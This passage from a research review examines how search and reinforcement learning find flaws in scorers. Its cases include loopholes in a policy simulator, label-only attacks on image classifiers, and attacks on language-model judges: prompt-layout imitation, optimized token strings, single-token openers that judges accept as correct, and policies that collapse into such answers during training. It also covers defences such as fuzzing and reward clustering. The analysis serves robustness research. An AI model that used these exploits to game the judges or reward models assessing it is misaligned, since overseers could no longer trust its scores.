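where $\eta$ is 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise, and $q$ is the plan's rank among the valid plans in its group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose three plans score 40, 55 and 900 points, and the best score so far is 50. If their ranks translate to 0, 0.5 and 1, the rewards are 0.5, 1.5 and 2. They would be the same if the last plan had scored 56.

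This supports the weak claim in a strict form, since the search had no gradient from the judge and almost no information about the size of improvements. It does not show that pass-or-fail verdicts would have been enough, because ranking six plans still separates them into up to six levels, and the ranks were based on points from an open-ended scale.

Variation mattered more than the scale of the penalties. Liu and colleagues multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20, which delayed the first loophole but barely changed recall. On three of the historical systems, they also changed the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes a language model's output more varied. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced recall from 70% to 57%, while raising it to 1.5 increased recall to 80%.

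### Flaws in the rules or flaws in the judge

The loopholes in SocioHack are in the written rules. A plan that uses hidden-city ticketing saves money under the regulation as written, so the simulator correctly awards the points, whereas a judge that accepts a lone brace as a correct answer is wrong. SocioHack shows that selection finds gaps between a rule and its purpose, but it is only indirect evidence on whether selection finds a judge's mistakes.

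Liu and colleagues tested whether the policy had been exploiting the simulator instead. They gave the policy model 441 pairs of plans, each pair written for the same prompt, and asked it which plan had earned points and which had not. It was right 53.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 66% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to pick whichever plan it read first. They take this weak performance as evidence that the discovered strategies are not simply products of the simulator's preferences.

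The test is weaker than it seems, because selection does not require the policy to predict the judge. Feldt's controllers exploited number overflow without being able to predict anything about it. A low score means that the policy could not predict the simulator's verdicts, but its plans may still have succeeded because of errors in those verdicts. Human annotators provided a better check, finding the simulator's interpretation of the plans' actions reasonable in 90% of their labels. This check did not cover the points awarded for those actions.

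The results for evolutionary search gave some sign of trouble here. On the historical rules, a language model rated its plans as more harmful than those from reinforcement learning (2.9 against 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 4) but less feasible (1.9 against 2.8). Liu and colleagues attribute this to invented institutional detail. Selecting plans with a simulator that accepts such inventions would produce the same pattern, but nobody tested that explanation.

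### A proposer that can read the scorer

Language-model-driven search is harder to use as evidence for selection alone because, unlike a random mutation, a model's proposal may carry information about the scorer. In SocioHack, the prompt lists what earns points. Cheng and colleagues advise describing the evaluation criteria in the prompt. In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models improve the code that directs an agent, and the proposing model sees task results, full records of the agent's attempts and diagnostic feedback. When such a search finds an exploit, the model may have worked it out from what it read, and the score may only have confirmed it.

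A proposer that has some idea of what the judge likes can make up for the lack of partial credit. In the five-part example, all-or-nothing scoring takes an average of 100,000 tries when each feature appears one time in ten, but only 32 when a model knows enough to include each feature half the time. A coarse score that protects well against random variation may therefore give almost no protection against a proposer that can guess the flaw.

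Independent sampling is the closest control, because it keeps the proposing model and removes inheritance. On SocioHack's historical rules, best-of-n reached 53.75% without any feedback and evolution reached 53.44%. The policy could already write most of what the searches found there, given the regulation and the list of points. It may also have read about the loopholes, since hidden-city ticketing and the other historical cases are public knowledge. Evolution improved on best-of-n by eight percentage points on the synthetic rules, where the policy could not have read about the specific cases, but gave no improvement on the fictional versions of the same systems.

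The models' understanding was incomplete, however. Besides failing to predict the simulator, the policy recognized only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative when asked to criticize those found by reinforcement learning. More information about the scorer didn't always help search. When Cheng and colleagues evolved programs to cut the cost of rented computers, showing the model only the total cost led to savings of 7.7%. Adding the five worst cases raised the savings to 13.0%, but a breakdown of every case lowered them to 10.2%, a drop they attribute to overfitting.

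So discoveries in the language-model searches come from both the proposer's knowledge and selection on the score. Isolating the effect of selection requires a proposer without such knowledge, such as random mutation in the older simulator cases.

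## Attacks on image classifiers that see only the label

Some attacks on image classifiers come close to selection without a knowledgeable proposer, because the attacking program changes pixels at random and learns about the classifier only from its outputs. Researchers also tried to protect these classifiers by hiding the gradient, which is the closest precedent for protecting a judge by making its score less smooth. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and used networks that are now old, so their query counts are only of historical interest.

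The attacks search for adversarial examples, which are images that the classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice. Here the classifier is the judge and the altered image is the exploit. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder and must produce a particular one, such as "dog" for a photograph of skiers.

### Defences that hid the gradient

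Defensive distillation, an early defence, shows how a gradient can vanish while the mistakes stay. A classifier turns its internal scores for the labels into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how sharply it separates them. If there are two labels and their internal scores differ by $g$, the leading label gets probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

The defender trains the network at a high temperature and then uses it at $T = 1$. Suppose $g$ is 300 and the training temperature was 100. The probability was 95% in training, but at $T = 1$ it is within about $10^{-130}$ of 1, a difference that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed probability stays at exactly 1 when the image changes slightly, so the slope is zero. Changing the temperature doesn't change the labels, so the network still makes the same mistakes.

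Brendel and colleagues recount that distilling networks at first cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from almost 100% to 0.5%. The rate returned to almost 100% when attackers differentiated the networks' internal scores instead of their probabilities.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker who has the classifier's weights. Seven relied on a missing or misleading gradient, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under attack for three of the six.

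| Defence | What spoils the gradient | How the attackers recovered one | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds each pixel value to a few levels | Steps, which have no useful derivative | Used the derivative of a smooth ramp instead | 50% | 0% |
| Resizes and pads the image at random | Randomness | Averaged the gradient over many random draws | 33% | 0% |
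| Redraws the image as a more typical one | A very long chain of computation | Used a simple derivative in place of the chain's | 46% | 9% |

The first defence rounds the image, which has the same effect on the gradient as rounding the verdict. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so a small change usually does nothing. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without rounding. The rounding therefore made the classifier less accurate under attack, apparently because the designers had trained it against an attack that the rounding had weakened.

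The two defences that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims.

The attackers in this study had the model's weights and reconstructed a gradient, so the study is not evidence that selection alone can find a judge's weaknesses. But best-of-n and GRPO never use the judge's gradient, so hiding the gradient would not slow them down.

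Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defence is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is reasonable in security, where an attacker can wait, but less so for a training run with a fixed budget.

### Estimating the slope from scores

An attacker who sees the classifier's scores but not its weights can estimate the slope by trial. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise and lower one pixel value by a tiny amount $h$ and compare the results:

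$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is computed from the classifier's scores, and $e_i$ means that only value $i$ changes. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries. To use fewer queries, the method updated 128 values at a time and confined the changes to a 32-by-32 grid stretched over the image. Each untargeted attack on Inception-v3, an image classifier, took at most 384,000 queries, and 88.9% succeeded. An attack with access to the classifier's weights always succeeded, with changes about a third as large.

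This method needs a very precise score. In one targeted attack, the classifier gave a picture of a bagel a 0.0006% probability of being a grand piano, and the program had to detect changes in that number after steps of 0.0001. The attack succeeded after about 3.9 million queries. If the classifier had rounded its probabilities to whole percentages, nearly every early comparison would have been a tie.

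Ilyas and colleagues needed far fewer queries because they changed all the pixels at once. They used an evolution strategy with 50 noisy copies of the image instead of the parameters. Their targeted attacks on the same type of network took a median of 11,550 queries.

Attacks do not need to estimate a slope either. According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), early genetic searches used scores less efficiently than slope-estimating attacks, but several later searches clearly outperformed those attacks without estimating slopes.

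### Searching with labels alone

If the classifier returns only a label, a small change to the image usually leaves the label the same and reveals nothing. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by making 50 more copies of each noisy copy, each with a little extra noise, and using the share that kept the wanted label as a score. All 50 keep it deep inside the region where the classifier gives that label, but only about half do at the region's edge, called the decision boundary.

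Each step therefore takes 50 times as many queries. Attacks that also saw the top label's probability took a median of 49,624 queries. Fifty times that is about 2.5 million, close to the 2.7 million that the label-only attack took. Almost all the extra queries seem to have gone into rebuilding a graded score from yes-or-no answers.

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, does not estimate a slope at all. Suppose the aim is a picture of a cat that the classifier labels "Dalmatian":

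1. The program starts from a real photograph of a Dalmatian, which already has the wanted label.
2. It takes a small random step sideways, then a small step towards the cat picture.
3. It keeps the new image if the label is still "Dalmatian" and discards it otherwise.
4. It repeats the last two steps.

After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only a cat. The attack used random variation and selection on a pass-or-fail verdict, with no gradient from the judge, so it directly supports the weak claim. Getting as close as possible to the original took many more queries. Untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, another classifier, averaged 1.2 million queries, while a strong attack with access to the weights used 16,000 queries and 16,000 gradient computations. Distillation did not stop the Boundary Attack, but it made the smallest changes the attack found larger in squared distance, by 17% on handwritten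 digits and by a factor of 2.3 on small colour photographs.

The Boundary Attack learns nothing from a rejected step except to stay put. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejections too. Their program first finds the boundary by repeated halving. It blends the current image with the original, checks the label, and continues with whichever half of the interval contains the change. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the starting distance. The program then tries $B$ small random directions $u_b$ from that point $x$ and averages them:

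$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

The function $\phi$ is 1 if the image keeps the wanted label and −1 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the step size. The average points approximately in the direction that raises the classifier's hidden score fastest. This works only close to the boundary, because elsewhere every direction gives the same label. The proof also assumes that the hidden score is smooth and that a threshold turns it into the label.

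The table gives query counts for attacks on classifiers of ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 possible labels.

| Attack | What it sees | Aim | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Any wrong label | Up to 384,000 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | A chosen label | 11,550 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its probability | A chosen label | 49,624 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label | A chosen label | 2.7 million (median) |
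| Boundary Attack | Top label | Any wrong label, smallest possible change | 1.2 million (average) |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | Any wrong label, change as small as in strong targeted attacks with the weights | 10,000 to 15,000 |

Only the three rows from Ilyas and colleagues are directly comparable. They found that hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200, but they measured this with one algorithm, and better algorithms probably reduce the factor. After 20,000 queries, the targeted version of HopSkipJump had reduced the median change to 0.091 on the brightness scale. This is still above the limit of 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues set, so the two results do not give a new ratio. But a defender who relies on coarse feedback to keep the number of queries high is assuming that nobody will find a method that needs fewer.

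Correcting a classifier's mistakes through adversarial training protected it much better than hiding its gradient through distillation. With 50,000 queries per image and the same maximum change per pixel, HopSkipJump succeeded on 99% of handwritten digits against a distilled network but on only 11% against an adversarially trained one. An attack that used the adversarially trained network's weights succeeded on only 7.4%.

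Defenders can also make querying harder. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest an "unknown" label for uncertain images, which would widen the decision boundary, and note that a service may flag many similar queries as fraud. Flagging would not suit a judge used in training, which normally receives many similar answers.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still regard gradient hiding as a failed defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers of ballot marks, states that "Gradient masking does not make a model secure." Some of the classifiers had zero gradients by accident, because their predictions were so confident that the probabilities rounded to exactly 0 or 1. A modified attack overcame this.

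*Keep It Real* (2025) tests for this kind of false security in defences that compress an image before classifying it. Against one of these defences, attacks did about as well when random noise replaced the gradient. The gradient had therefore not been helping the attacks, and the apparent robustness was probably due to masking. Defences that reconstructed the image more realistically gained robustness that masking did not explain.

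The closest modern analogue to a rounded score is a quantized network, which stores its numbers at only a few levels to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that rounding makes the network's gradient zero almost everywhere but does not make the network secure. An attacker can search using only queries, or build the attack on a smooth, full-precision network and use it on the rounded one. The second method works only if the two networks make similar mistakes.

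Label-only attacks have continued to improve. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports an attack that uses queries more efficiently than 13 earlier methods. Targeted attacks, at least, still need a starting point. *GuidedRay* (September 2026) gives the attacker at least one image that the classifier already places in the target class.

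### From pixels to text

A starting image is easy to find. Any photograph of a dog will do for the label "dog", and random noise usually works for an untargeted attack. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the program can blend two images in any proportion and get arbitrarily close to the boundary. The attacker can also measure the exact distance to the original picture without querying the classifier. A label-only attack therefore has a smooth signal, but it comes from this distance measurement rather than from the classifier.

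Two essays can't be blended the way an image of a Dalmatian can be blended with an image of a cat. A program could replace one essay's sentences with the other's and use binary search to find where the verdict flips. But the smallest edit to text is a whole word or piece of a word, which can reverse the meaning, so text has no close counterpart to averaging over tiny random directions. The query counts for images are therefore a poor guide to how many queries a search over text would need.

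Search is still possible when the edits are discrete. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that evolved malicious PDF files until a detector classed them as harmless, though they still behaved maliciously.

A bigger obstacle is that a search for a judge's flaws often has no accepted bad answer to start from, whereas the image attacks start with an input that already has the wanted label and then disguise it. Finding the first accepted bad answer may take most of the effort. If no answer passes and the judge gives no credit for near misses, the search can only keep sampling, as in the all-or-nothing version of the five-part exploit.

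On an easy problem, the starting point could instead be a correct answer. An auditor's program could delete or garble a little of it at a time, keep every version that still passes, and perhaps end with a worthless answer such as a single brace. The auditor gives this search its direction, as the distance to the cat picture does in the Boundary Attack. Pass-or-fail training has no such direction, because a sound answer and a garbled one earn the same reward if both pass. Adding a reward for brevity could provide one, since the policy would then earn more for each sentence it dropped while still passing.

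## Query-based searches for answers that language-model judges overrate

Attacks on language-model judges edit words instead of pixels, and they usually look for one bad answer that scores well on every question. How much we can learn about selection from a successful attack depends on what the attacker saw of the judge's output, how many times the attacker queried the judge, and how good the starting point was.

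### A constant answer that beat the best chatbots

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues attacked AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's. Their entry gave the same useless answer to every instruction. The benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

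Constant answers, which use the same text for every question, won less than 1% of comparisons when they contained self-praise or an instruction to pick them. Zheng and colleagues then designed an answer by hand that imitates the layout of the judge's own instructions, so that the judge mistakes part of the answer for the material it is supposed to compare. It won 76.8% of comparisons, while the best verified chatbot at the time won 57.5%. Adding a string of tokens found by an automated search raised the win rate to 86.5%.

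At each step, the program changed one token at random, had the judge compare the new version with the reference answers on ten instructions, and kept the change unless the total result got worse. The 384 steps took 3,840 judge calls, or 7,680 if the program tried the answer in both positions. Shorter searches raised the score on Arena-Hard-Auto from 67.2 to 83.0 with about 770 calls, and on MT-Bench from 7.75 to 9.55 out of 10 with about 260.

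All of this is selection without the judge's gradient, as the weak claim requires. It is much poorer evidence for the strong claim, because the program did not work from the judge's verdicts. It tried to reduce the penalty

$$-\log p(\text{the constant answer wins})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge assigns to that verdict. If a change raises $p$ from 0.1% to 0.2%, the constant answer still loses the comparison, but the penalty falls from 6.9 to 6.2 and the program keeps the change. The search therefore had a finely graded signal.

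The search also needed the hand-designed answer. An optimized string of tokens on its own was ineffective against GPT-4, and two earlier attacks that build a phrase by search won 0.0% of comparisons when Zheng and colleagues adapted them to constant answers. People found the main flaw, and the search added 9.7 percentage points to the win rate. Simpler versions of the hand-designed answer won 16.9% and 38.8% of comparisons, so parts of the structure were enough to win sometimes. A search that varied the structure might have built on these partial successes, but one that swaps single tokens is unlikely to assemble the whole structure.

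On other judges, most of the win rate came from the search. Against Llama-3-70B, the hand-designed answer had a length-controlled win rate of 0.4% and won none of the 805 comparisons outright. Searching for 8,192 steps on eight instructions, which took at least 65,536 judge calls, raised the win rate to 95.1%.

Seeing the probabilities probably mattered a great deal in that case. A program that saw only verdicts would most likely have started with eight losses out of eight, and nearly every change would have left that score the same. If a judge picks its verdict at random in proportion to its probabilities, a program can estimate them by repeating the query, but telling a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% chance takes roughly ten thousand calls per version. Zheng and colleagues set their judges to return the most probable verdict every time, so repeating the query would not have helped a program estimate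 the probabilities.

### Phrases learned on one judge and tried on another

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, built a phrase from scratch, one word at a time. At each step, their program tried every word in an English vocabulary as the next word, appended the resulting phrase to up to 40 summaries, and kept the word that raised the average score most. A four-word phrase therefore takes up to 160,000 judge calls for every thousand words in the vocabulary.

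The judge, FlanT5-xl, is a small language model that marks texts from 1 to 5. The program did not use the mark itself but its expected value:

$$\hat s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,P(k)$$

If a judge gives a 3 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1, its expected score is 3.1. Anyone who can read these probabilities therefore gets an almost continuous score from a five-value scale.

Each source text had 16 summaries, so a summary with no phrase attached had an average rank of 8.5. Attaching the four-word phrase brought the average rank to 1.03, so almost any summary came first. The same kind of search achieved little when the judge compared two texts instead of scoring one. Adding four words raised the attacked text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%.

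Raina and colleagues suggest that this is because a fair comparison shows the two texts in both orders, so the phrase has to make the judge choose "A" in one order and "B" in the other. But the judge was still almost as robust when they fixed the attacked text's position, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Comparison also doesn't protect judges in general, since AlpacaEval's judge compares pairs too and can still be fooled.

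When tested on other judges, the phrase for summary quality raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 3.74 to 4.44 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52 and Mistral-7B's from 1.92 to 1.83. Phrases for rating dialogue transferred better. In the AlpacaEval study, the hand-designed answer's win rate fell from 76.8% to 13.5% when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate of the optimized version, whose tokens the search had fitted to GPT-4, fell from 86.5% to 0.4%.

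Transfer offers a way around coarse scores. One can search using an open model whose probabilities are visible, then use what the search finds against a judge that only passes or fails answers. These results suggest that this sometimes works, but less well the more closely the search has fitted the first judge.

Raina and colleagues also tried using the judge's gradient to improve their finished phrases. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses the gradient to choose which tokens to swap. The average rank for summaries worsened from 1.03 to 2.42. A phrase that already ranks first nearly every time has no room to improve, so the test is weak evidence about the gradient's value from a fresh start. Still, a gradient is a less reliable guide in text than in images, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts.

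### Fifteen attacks with different access

A broader comparison comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, which they updated in August 2026. They ran 15 attacks on four judges of machine translation, starting from deliberately poor translations. Eight attacks were fixed changes that used no feedback, such as inserting a standard template. The other seven were searches:

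- Three used the judge's responses.
- One, the method from the AlpacaEval study, used output probabilities.
- Two searched on a model whose weights the attacker holds. One of these, GCG, uses that model's gradient.
- One was the word-by-word method of Raina and colleagues, run on a separate model.

A fixed template that combines several tricks ranked first on all four judges and all three measures. It succeeded on 94.6% of translations when the judge scored them one at a time. When the judge compared a poor translation with the reference, the template made the judge fail to pick the reference 51% of the time. Among the searches, those that used the judge's responses did best. The word-by-word search and the two searches that needed a model's weights did badly, raising scores by less than the measured change in the translations' quality would justify.

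The comparison shows that a person's idea of how judges fail can work better than any of these searches. It does not show that the gradient is useless. When an attack searched on one model and its result then had to fool another, the comparison measured transfer as much as access. All the searches also had fixed budgets, which Li, Xu and colleagues do not convert into query counts.

The success rates need care too. For single marks, an attack counts as successful if

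$$\frac{\text{change in mark}}{10} - \text{change in measured quality} > 0$$

An inserted template usually makes a translation worse. If the mark stays at 3 while the measured quality falls slightly, the attack still counts as a success by this definition. The average size of the left-hand side is more informative than the success rate. For GPT-5, seven attacks succeeded 83% of the time on average, but the average size was 0.12, or about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. For the open model gpt-oss-120B, the averages were 92% and 2.6 points. One attack, which tells the judge to ignore its context, reached 8.6 points on that model.

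Li, Xu and colleagues also attacked PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud that returns an overall score and five partial scores. A second language model repeatedly rewrote a flawed answer, seeing only these scores and no probabilities or gradient. This search, which is the kind of selection the weak claim describes, produced no stable gain.

They then added irrelevant text of various lengths to the end of the answer. The average partial score varied with length between about 3 and 8, and on the service's stronger version the overall score was about 1 at two lengths and about 8 at another. The score is fine-grained, but a small change in the text can change it sharply. Evolutionary search would struggle with such a score, but trying many lengths and keeping the best works well. Both results come from a single answer, so they don't show how often this happens.

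### Flaws that need almost no search

The flaws that Lyu and colleagues later planted in their policies came partly from a training accident. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution and returned yes or no. The policy stopped solving problems and its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, containing only the sort of phrase that introduces a solution, but the judge kept accepting them.

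The reward was binary and, as far as the account shows, no one had planted these phrases, so this run supports the weak claim more directly than any of the searches above. The policy succeeded partly because solutions often begin with such a phrase, and a policy that already writes it only has to stop early.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten fixed answers on a range of judges. Four were blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were short openers in several languages. This involves little searching, since it takes only ten judge calls per question. The table shows how often judges accepted these answers on a set of general-knowledge questions.

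| Judge | Average over the ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51% | 71% |
| Omni-Judge, trained for marking | 20% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 29% |
| General-Verifier, trained for marking | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

At the highest rates, the judge's resolution barely affects how long it takes to find the flaw. Someone who tries one of these answers on Llama-3-70B needs one or two attempts. But the lowest rates don't hold for every kind of question. GPT-o1 accepted one of the openers 11% of the time on harder open-domain questions, and General-Verifier accepted a blank answer on 67% of problems in a mathematics set.

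Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped, but asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives an explanation that is consistent with these results. It attributes one such vulnerability to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the answer, a tendency that is stronger in larger models.

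### Searching with yes-or-no verdicts

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) came close to searching with verdicts alone. They attacked judges that answer yes or no, without using a list of known tricks. For each of 50 sample questions, they had the judge model itself generate likely continuations of a solution, each one to seven tokens long. They then put each string in place of the answer and kept those that turned a "no" into a "yes".

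The proposals did not depend on whether earlier strings had fooled the judge, so the method resembles best-of-n sampling more than evolution. It used the judge's probabilities, first to propose likely strings and then to help rank those that had passed. Another language model could perhaps have written the proposals, but that would be a different experiment. For each question, the search kept 300 one-token strings, and this number fell to 5 for seven-token strings, which implies between about 16,500 and 90,000 verdicts for each judge and set of problems.

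In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set, more than 90% of the problems had at least one string that fooled the judge. This measure makes the search look more effective than it is because there are so many strings, 936 of them for Llama-3.3-70B on one mathematics set. If each of those had fooled the judge on a random 1% of problems, at least one would have worked on 99.99% of them. The median string fooled a judge on 30% of problems, which is a better indication of how serious the flaws are. One everyday word fooled Qwen3-30B on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the set.

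The strings were much less effective when Li, Wu and Liu appended them to a wrong solution instead of replacing it. They fooled Omni-Judge 58% of the time, Llama-3.2-3B 27.5%, and the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23%. They never fooled two judges that other researchers had trained to grade answers. This kind of exploit therefore mostly works for a policy that doesn't try to solve the problem.

Li, Wu and Liu chose likely strings because a policy can only be rewarded for what it writes. They measure likelihood by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a language model chooses among at each token. Their strings have perplexities from 1 to 100, compared with a million or more for strings from gradient-based attacks. Gradient attacks may therefore expose flaws that training would never reach. But even natural strings can be very rare, since at a perplexity of 10 a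 three-token string appears about once in a thousand attempts and a seven-token string about once in ten million. These figures also rely on the judge's probabilities, which differ from a policy's.

To test whether policies find such flaws on their own, they trained policies with GRPO against the yes-or-no judge Qwen3-30B without supplying any strings. Five of ten runs on one mathematics set, and three of ten on another, collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted. The three control runs by Lyu and colleagues, described earlier, had found nothing without planting, but they used a different judge and policy. It also would not be surprising for all three to find nothing even if each had a 40% chance of finding a flaw.

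The table sets the searches side by side.

| Search | What it saw | Where it started | Judge calls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 | Probability of each verdict | Hand-designed answer | 3,840 to 7,680 | Win rate from 76.8% to 86.5% |
| Same method, Llama-3-70B | Probability of each verdict | Same answer | 65,536 or more | Win rate from 0.4% to 95.1% |
| Raina and colleagues | Probability of each mark | Nothing | Up to 160,000 per thousand words of vocabulary | Average rank from 8.5 to 1.03 |
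| Li, Xu and colleagues, PAI-Judge | Six numeric scores | One flawed answer | Not reported | No stable gain |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes or no | Ten fixed answers | Ten per question | 0.7% to 66% accepted on average |
| Li, Wu and Liu, string search | Yes or no, and token probabilities | Nothing | About 16,500 to 90,000 | Median string accepted on 30% of problems |
| Li, Wu and Liu, GRPO | Yes or no | A policy given no strings | One training run each | 8 of 20 runs collapsed |

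Every successful search that improved an answer step by step used the judge's probabilities. Where yes-or-no verdicts were enough, the flaw was a short, ordinary piece of text that the search did not have to build up in parts. This matches the five-part example, in which an all-or-nothing score makes only multi-part exploits hard to find.

The results differ in too many other ways to prove the point, but they do show that a flaw found in a judge that gives verdicts can also affect one that gives scores. Li, Wu and Liu took strings found on a yes-or-no judge with 3 billion parameters and tried them on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. The strings raised the share of poor answers scored 4 or higher from 38% to 81%.

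### Searching one's own judge before training

A developer can run the same searches first. Software testers call this fuzzing. They feed a program many odd inputs and record which ones make it fail. A judge fails when it passes a worthless answer, and the developer can add each such answer to the judge's training data with the verdict "no".

The simplest repair needs no search. Zhao and colleagues kept only the first sentence of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained new judges, which almost never accepted the ten fixed answers and still agreed closely with human markers. But when Li, Wu and Liu tried their larger collection of strings on a judge of this kind, at least one string passed on 2% to 10% of problems. The repair had covered the flaws its designers knew about and many similar ones, but not all.

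Li, Wu and Liu trained judges on the strings they had found. Acceptance of strings from the same collection fell from 99% to 4% for Qwen3-30B and to zero for Omni-Judge. A harder test used strings from a separate collection, found on other families of models, of which Omni-Judge had accepted about 32% before training. Training on a random selection of strings left that rate unchanged, while training on a selection spread over nine types of flaw lowered it to 10%. The repaired judge also accepted 12% of 3,954 new strings found in a further search. The variety of the training strings thus mattered more than their number. A developer who tests only with strings like those in the training data will think the judge much safer than it is.

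The repair also worked in training. None of the 20 GRPO runs against the repaired Qwen3-30B collapsed, compared with eight of 20 before. On the second mathematics set, three of ten runs collapsed before the repair and none after, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Li, Wu and Liu report a clearer difference on both sets using a statistical test that does not count collapses.

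Selection can also be applied to the judge's instructions. Using only the judge's verdicts as feedback, Li, Xu and colleagues varied one component of the prompt at a time and kept the version with which a chosen attack fooled the judge least often. For Mistral-7B, the attack's success rate fell from 96% to 14%. For OpenChat-3.5, the model on which they had tuned the prompt, the average success rate over three attacks rose from 2.1% with the original prompt to 6.1%.

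## Experiments that make the judge's score coarser

Developers have to find a judge's mistakes before they can repair it, but they can round its scores without knowing what those mistakes are. Rounding would therefore be an easy protection if it worked. Viswanathan and colleagues tested rounding by training policies on raw and rounded scores from the same judges.

### Rounding by the judge's own uncertainty

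They describe a judge with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that the judge scores the better of two answers higher. Oversensitivity is the probability that it gives noticeably different scores to two equally good answers:

$$P\big(|r(a)-r(b)| > \epsilon \,\mid\, u(a)=u(b)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the judge's score, $u$ is true quality, and $\epsilon$ is a gap small enough to ignore. The judge's specificity is one minus its oversensitivity.

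Good rounding requires thresholds between levels of quality, and a developer doesn't know where those are. The proposed method, reward clustering, sets them separately for each prompt:

1. The judge scores each answer four times with a random 2% of its network switched off, a technique called dropout. The spread of the four scores estimates how uncertain the judge is about that answer.
2. For each pair of answers, the program calculates the probability that their scores really lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other.
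3. It merges answers into groups, as long as every pair in a group has a high enough probability, such as 80%.
4. It ranks the groups by average score, and each answer's reward is the rank of its group.

This does not change the judge's parameters, and it makes training about 15% slower. It needs a value for $\Delta$, which Viswanathan and colleagues chose using 13 handwritten prompts.

Clustering would only partly fix the judge's scores on the Wimbledon question. Skywork V1 gave five right answers −1.3, −1.7, −8.2, −15.4 and −19.3, and two wrong ones −18.8 and −21.9. With $\Delta = 10$, the value used for this judge, and little variation from dropout, the method would form two groups. The first three right answers would share the top group, so the judge's preference among them would no longer matter. The other two right answers would share the bottom group with both wrong ones.

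On a benchmark of prompts with several equally good answers, clustering made every judge less oversensitive, at some cost in discriminative ability:

| Judge | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
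| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The benchmark also included pass-or-fail scores, with the median score as the pass mark. Discriminative ability fell to between 66% and 68% for all four judges. The median is a poor pass mark because it passes about half the answers to every prompt, however many are right. Viswanathan and colleagues report no training run with these pass-or-fail scores, so their training results cover only clustering.

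Even a well-placed pass mark hides some real differences when the judge's errors are large. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half the gap between a good answer and a bad one, the paper's formulas imply that the raw score ranks the good answer higher 92% of the time and the bad one higher 8% of the time. With a pass mark halfway between the two, only the good answer passes in 71% of cases and only the bad one in 2.5%. In the remaining 27%, both pass or both fail. Training on these pass/fail verdicts would favor the bad answer less often, but the policy would also learn less from each comparison.

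### A planted preference for hedging

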